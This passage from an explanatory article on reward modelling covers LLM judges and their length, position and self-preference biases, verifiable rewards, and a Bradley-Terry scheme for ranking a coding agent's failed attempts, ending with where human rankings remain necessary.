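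The training used no human rankings. GPT-4.1 labelled the preference pairs, wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. The researchers used the same model throughout so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the judge couldn't distort the results. The win rates therefore measure how well each method passes on GPT-4.1's preferences, not which chatbot patients or doctors would prefer.

Even measured against GPT-4.1's preferences, the rubrics were inaccurate on strong answers, where accuracy matters most. When both answers came from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the first version of the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40% of the time, and refinement raised this to between 42% and 49%. These figures can fall below 50% because they count ties as mistakes. On weaker answers, the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 66% to 70% of the time.

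### Biases in the judge

Language models used as judges have biases, some of which resemble those of human raters, such as a preference for longer answers. RM-Bench tests for this by making the wrong answer longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. A generative model trained on all of HelpSteer3 scored 91.2% when style favoured the right answer and 71.2% when it favoured the wrong one, so writing a critique doesn't prevent a judge from choosing a wrong answer because of its style.

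Training data made more difference. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia found that their English Bradley-Terry model picked a short correct answer over a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but over a long wrong one only 59.8%. For their Bradley-Terry model trained on other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. That model's overall score also fell much less between the easy and hard versions of RM-Bench, from 86.5% to 80.0%, than the score of any generative model they trained.

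Judges can also favour an answer because of its position. The usual remedy is to shuffle the order, as Zhang and colleagues did. Suppose a judge would pick A 70% of the time on merit, but picks it 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second. Shuffling brings the average back to 70%, but order still biases each verdict. Asking in both orders and combining the results removes more of the bias, but takes twice as many calls to the judge. Zhang and colleagues also told the judge to ignore length and order, but didn't measure whether this worked.

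Self-preference is harder to remove. GPT-4 tends to score its own answers higher, along with those of models trained to write like it. The Nvidia researchers avoided GPT-4 labels partly for this reason and barred their raters from using language models. A developer can at least choose a judge from a different model family than the chatbot's and check the result with several other judges.

The size of a measured improvement can depend heavily on which model evaluates it. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba retrained a chatbot with their judge and compared it with one trained without the bonus for good reasons. Their chatbot led by 23 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro as the evaluator, but by about 5 with Qwen3 Max. It came out ahead with all four evaluators.

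### Checking the answer by program

Some tasks don't need a judge. A program can compare the chatbot's final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run its code against a set of tests, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training on these results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it uses no preferences or fitted score. Checking a number takes almost no time, although running tests on a large software project can be slow.

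The check covers only what someone has written a test for. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia asked their raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on the resulting code comparisons did poorly on benchmarks that score correctness alone, getting 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions. The raters were also judging qualities that the tests don't measure, and a programmer who has to maintain the code probably cares about those too.

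The problem of lucky guesses also returns when a question has few possible answers. A chatbot can get a true-or-false question right even when its reasoning is worthless. Developers usually drop such questions or rewrite them so that the chatbot has to supply the answer itself.

Pass-or-fail marks also give no information when every attempt gets the same mark. In GRPO, if all eight attempts in a group fail, each gets an advantage of zero. The chatbot then learns nothing from them, even if one attempt found the bug and another never opened the right file. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, all eight fail 43% of the time.

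### Bradley-Terry among the failures

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) uses Bradley-Terry to distinguish between failed attempts by a coding agent. The model being trained makes eight attempts to fix each software bug, and automatic tests determine which pass. The same model then compares pairs of its own failed attempts, picks the one that made more useful progress, and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong. It sees a reference solution while judging but not while attempting the fix.

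They turn these verdicts into a score s for each attempt by minimising

L = −Σ α ln σ(s_winner − s_loser) + (λ/2) Σ s²

where α is 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of the preference. The sum on the left is the Bradley-Terry loss, scaled by strength as in HelpSteer2-Preference. The term on the right keeps the scores finite when an attempt wins all its comparisons.

To save computation, the system compares eight attempts in 20 pairings instead of all 28, and tends to match attempts with similar records, as in a Swiss-style chess tournament. Counting wins would be simpler than fitting scores, but like the pointwise classifier, it would not account for differences between opponents. The system uses the fitted scores only for these eight attempts, not to predict anything about new ones, so the method is much closer to Zermelo's rating of tournament players than to a reward model.

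The software then rescales the scores and limits the reward to between −0.15 and +0.15. A pass always earns 1, so a failed attempt can't outrank a working fix, however promising its debugging. The rescaling discards information when few attempts fail. If only two fail, one gets +0.15 and the other −0.15, even if the preference was slight.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, the method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.1% to 34.7% and a 32-billion-parameter model's from 34.4% to 35.5%. In a separate test, random rewards of the same size brought no improvement, so the rankings must carry some information. The gains are small compared with the variation between evaluation runs (up to 1.7 points), but they appeared in every setting. Training took about 20% longer. Wu and colleagues also tried scoring each attempt against a rubric and saw no clear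 improvement, though they didn't tune that version. They didn't test whether a simple count of wins would do as well as Bradley-Terry.

If a judge only compares answers, the developer still has to turn those comparisons into scores. The Alibaba researchers did this with a knockout tournament in which an answer is out after two losses. Bradley-Terry can also do this, and its assumption is easier to defend here because one judge applies one set of instructions to a few attempts at the same task.

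### Where human rankings remain necessary

Generative reward models learn from human choices, and the best of them also learn from human explanations. A prompted judge or a rubric can be used in training without either kind of data, but someone still has to check whether its verdicts match what people want. Researchers detected the flawed critiques that accompanied 26% to 44% of correct choices only because raters had written down their own reasons.

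People are hardest to replace where nobody can write down the criteria. For example, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia point out that no program can verify the creativity, pace and plot of an engaging story. Zhang and colleagues left creative writing out of the general prompts for one of their training sets, along with any other request that has no objectively better answer, such as one for a good bedtime story. A dull story can still meet a rubric that requires a dragon and a happy ending.

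Developers seem to divide the work accordingly. Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe, for instance, kept its Bradley-Terry reward model for the RLHF stage. Other developers rely more on automatic judgement. Zhang and colleagues cite Kimi K2, a 2025 model whose training included a model's critiques of answers against a set of criteria. OpenAI has some of the strongest model judges available, but Project Lily still relies on people to mark ChatGPT's replies.
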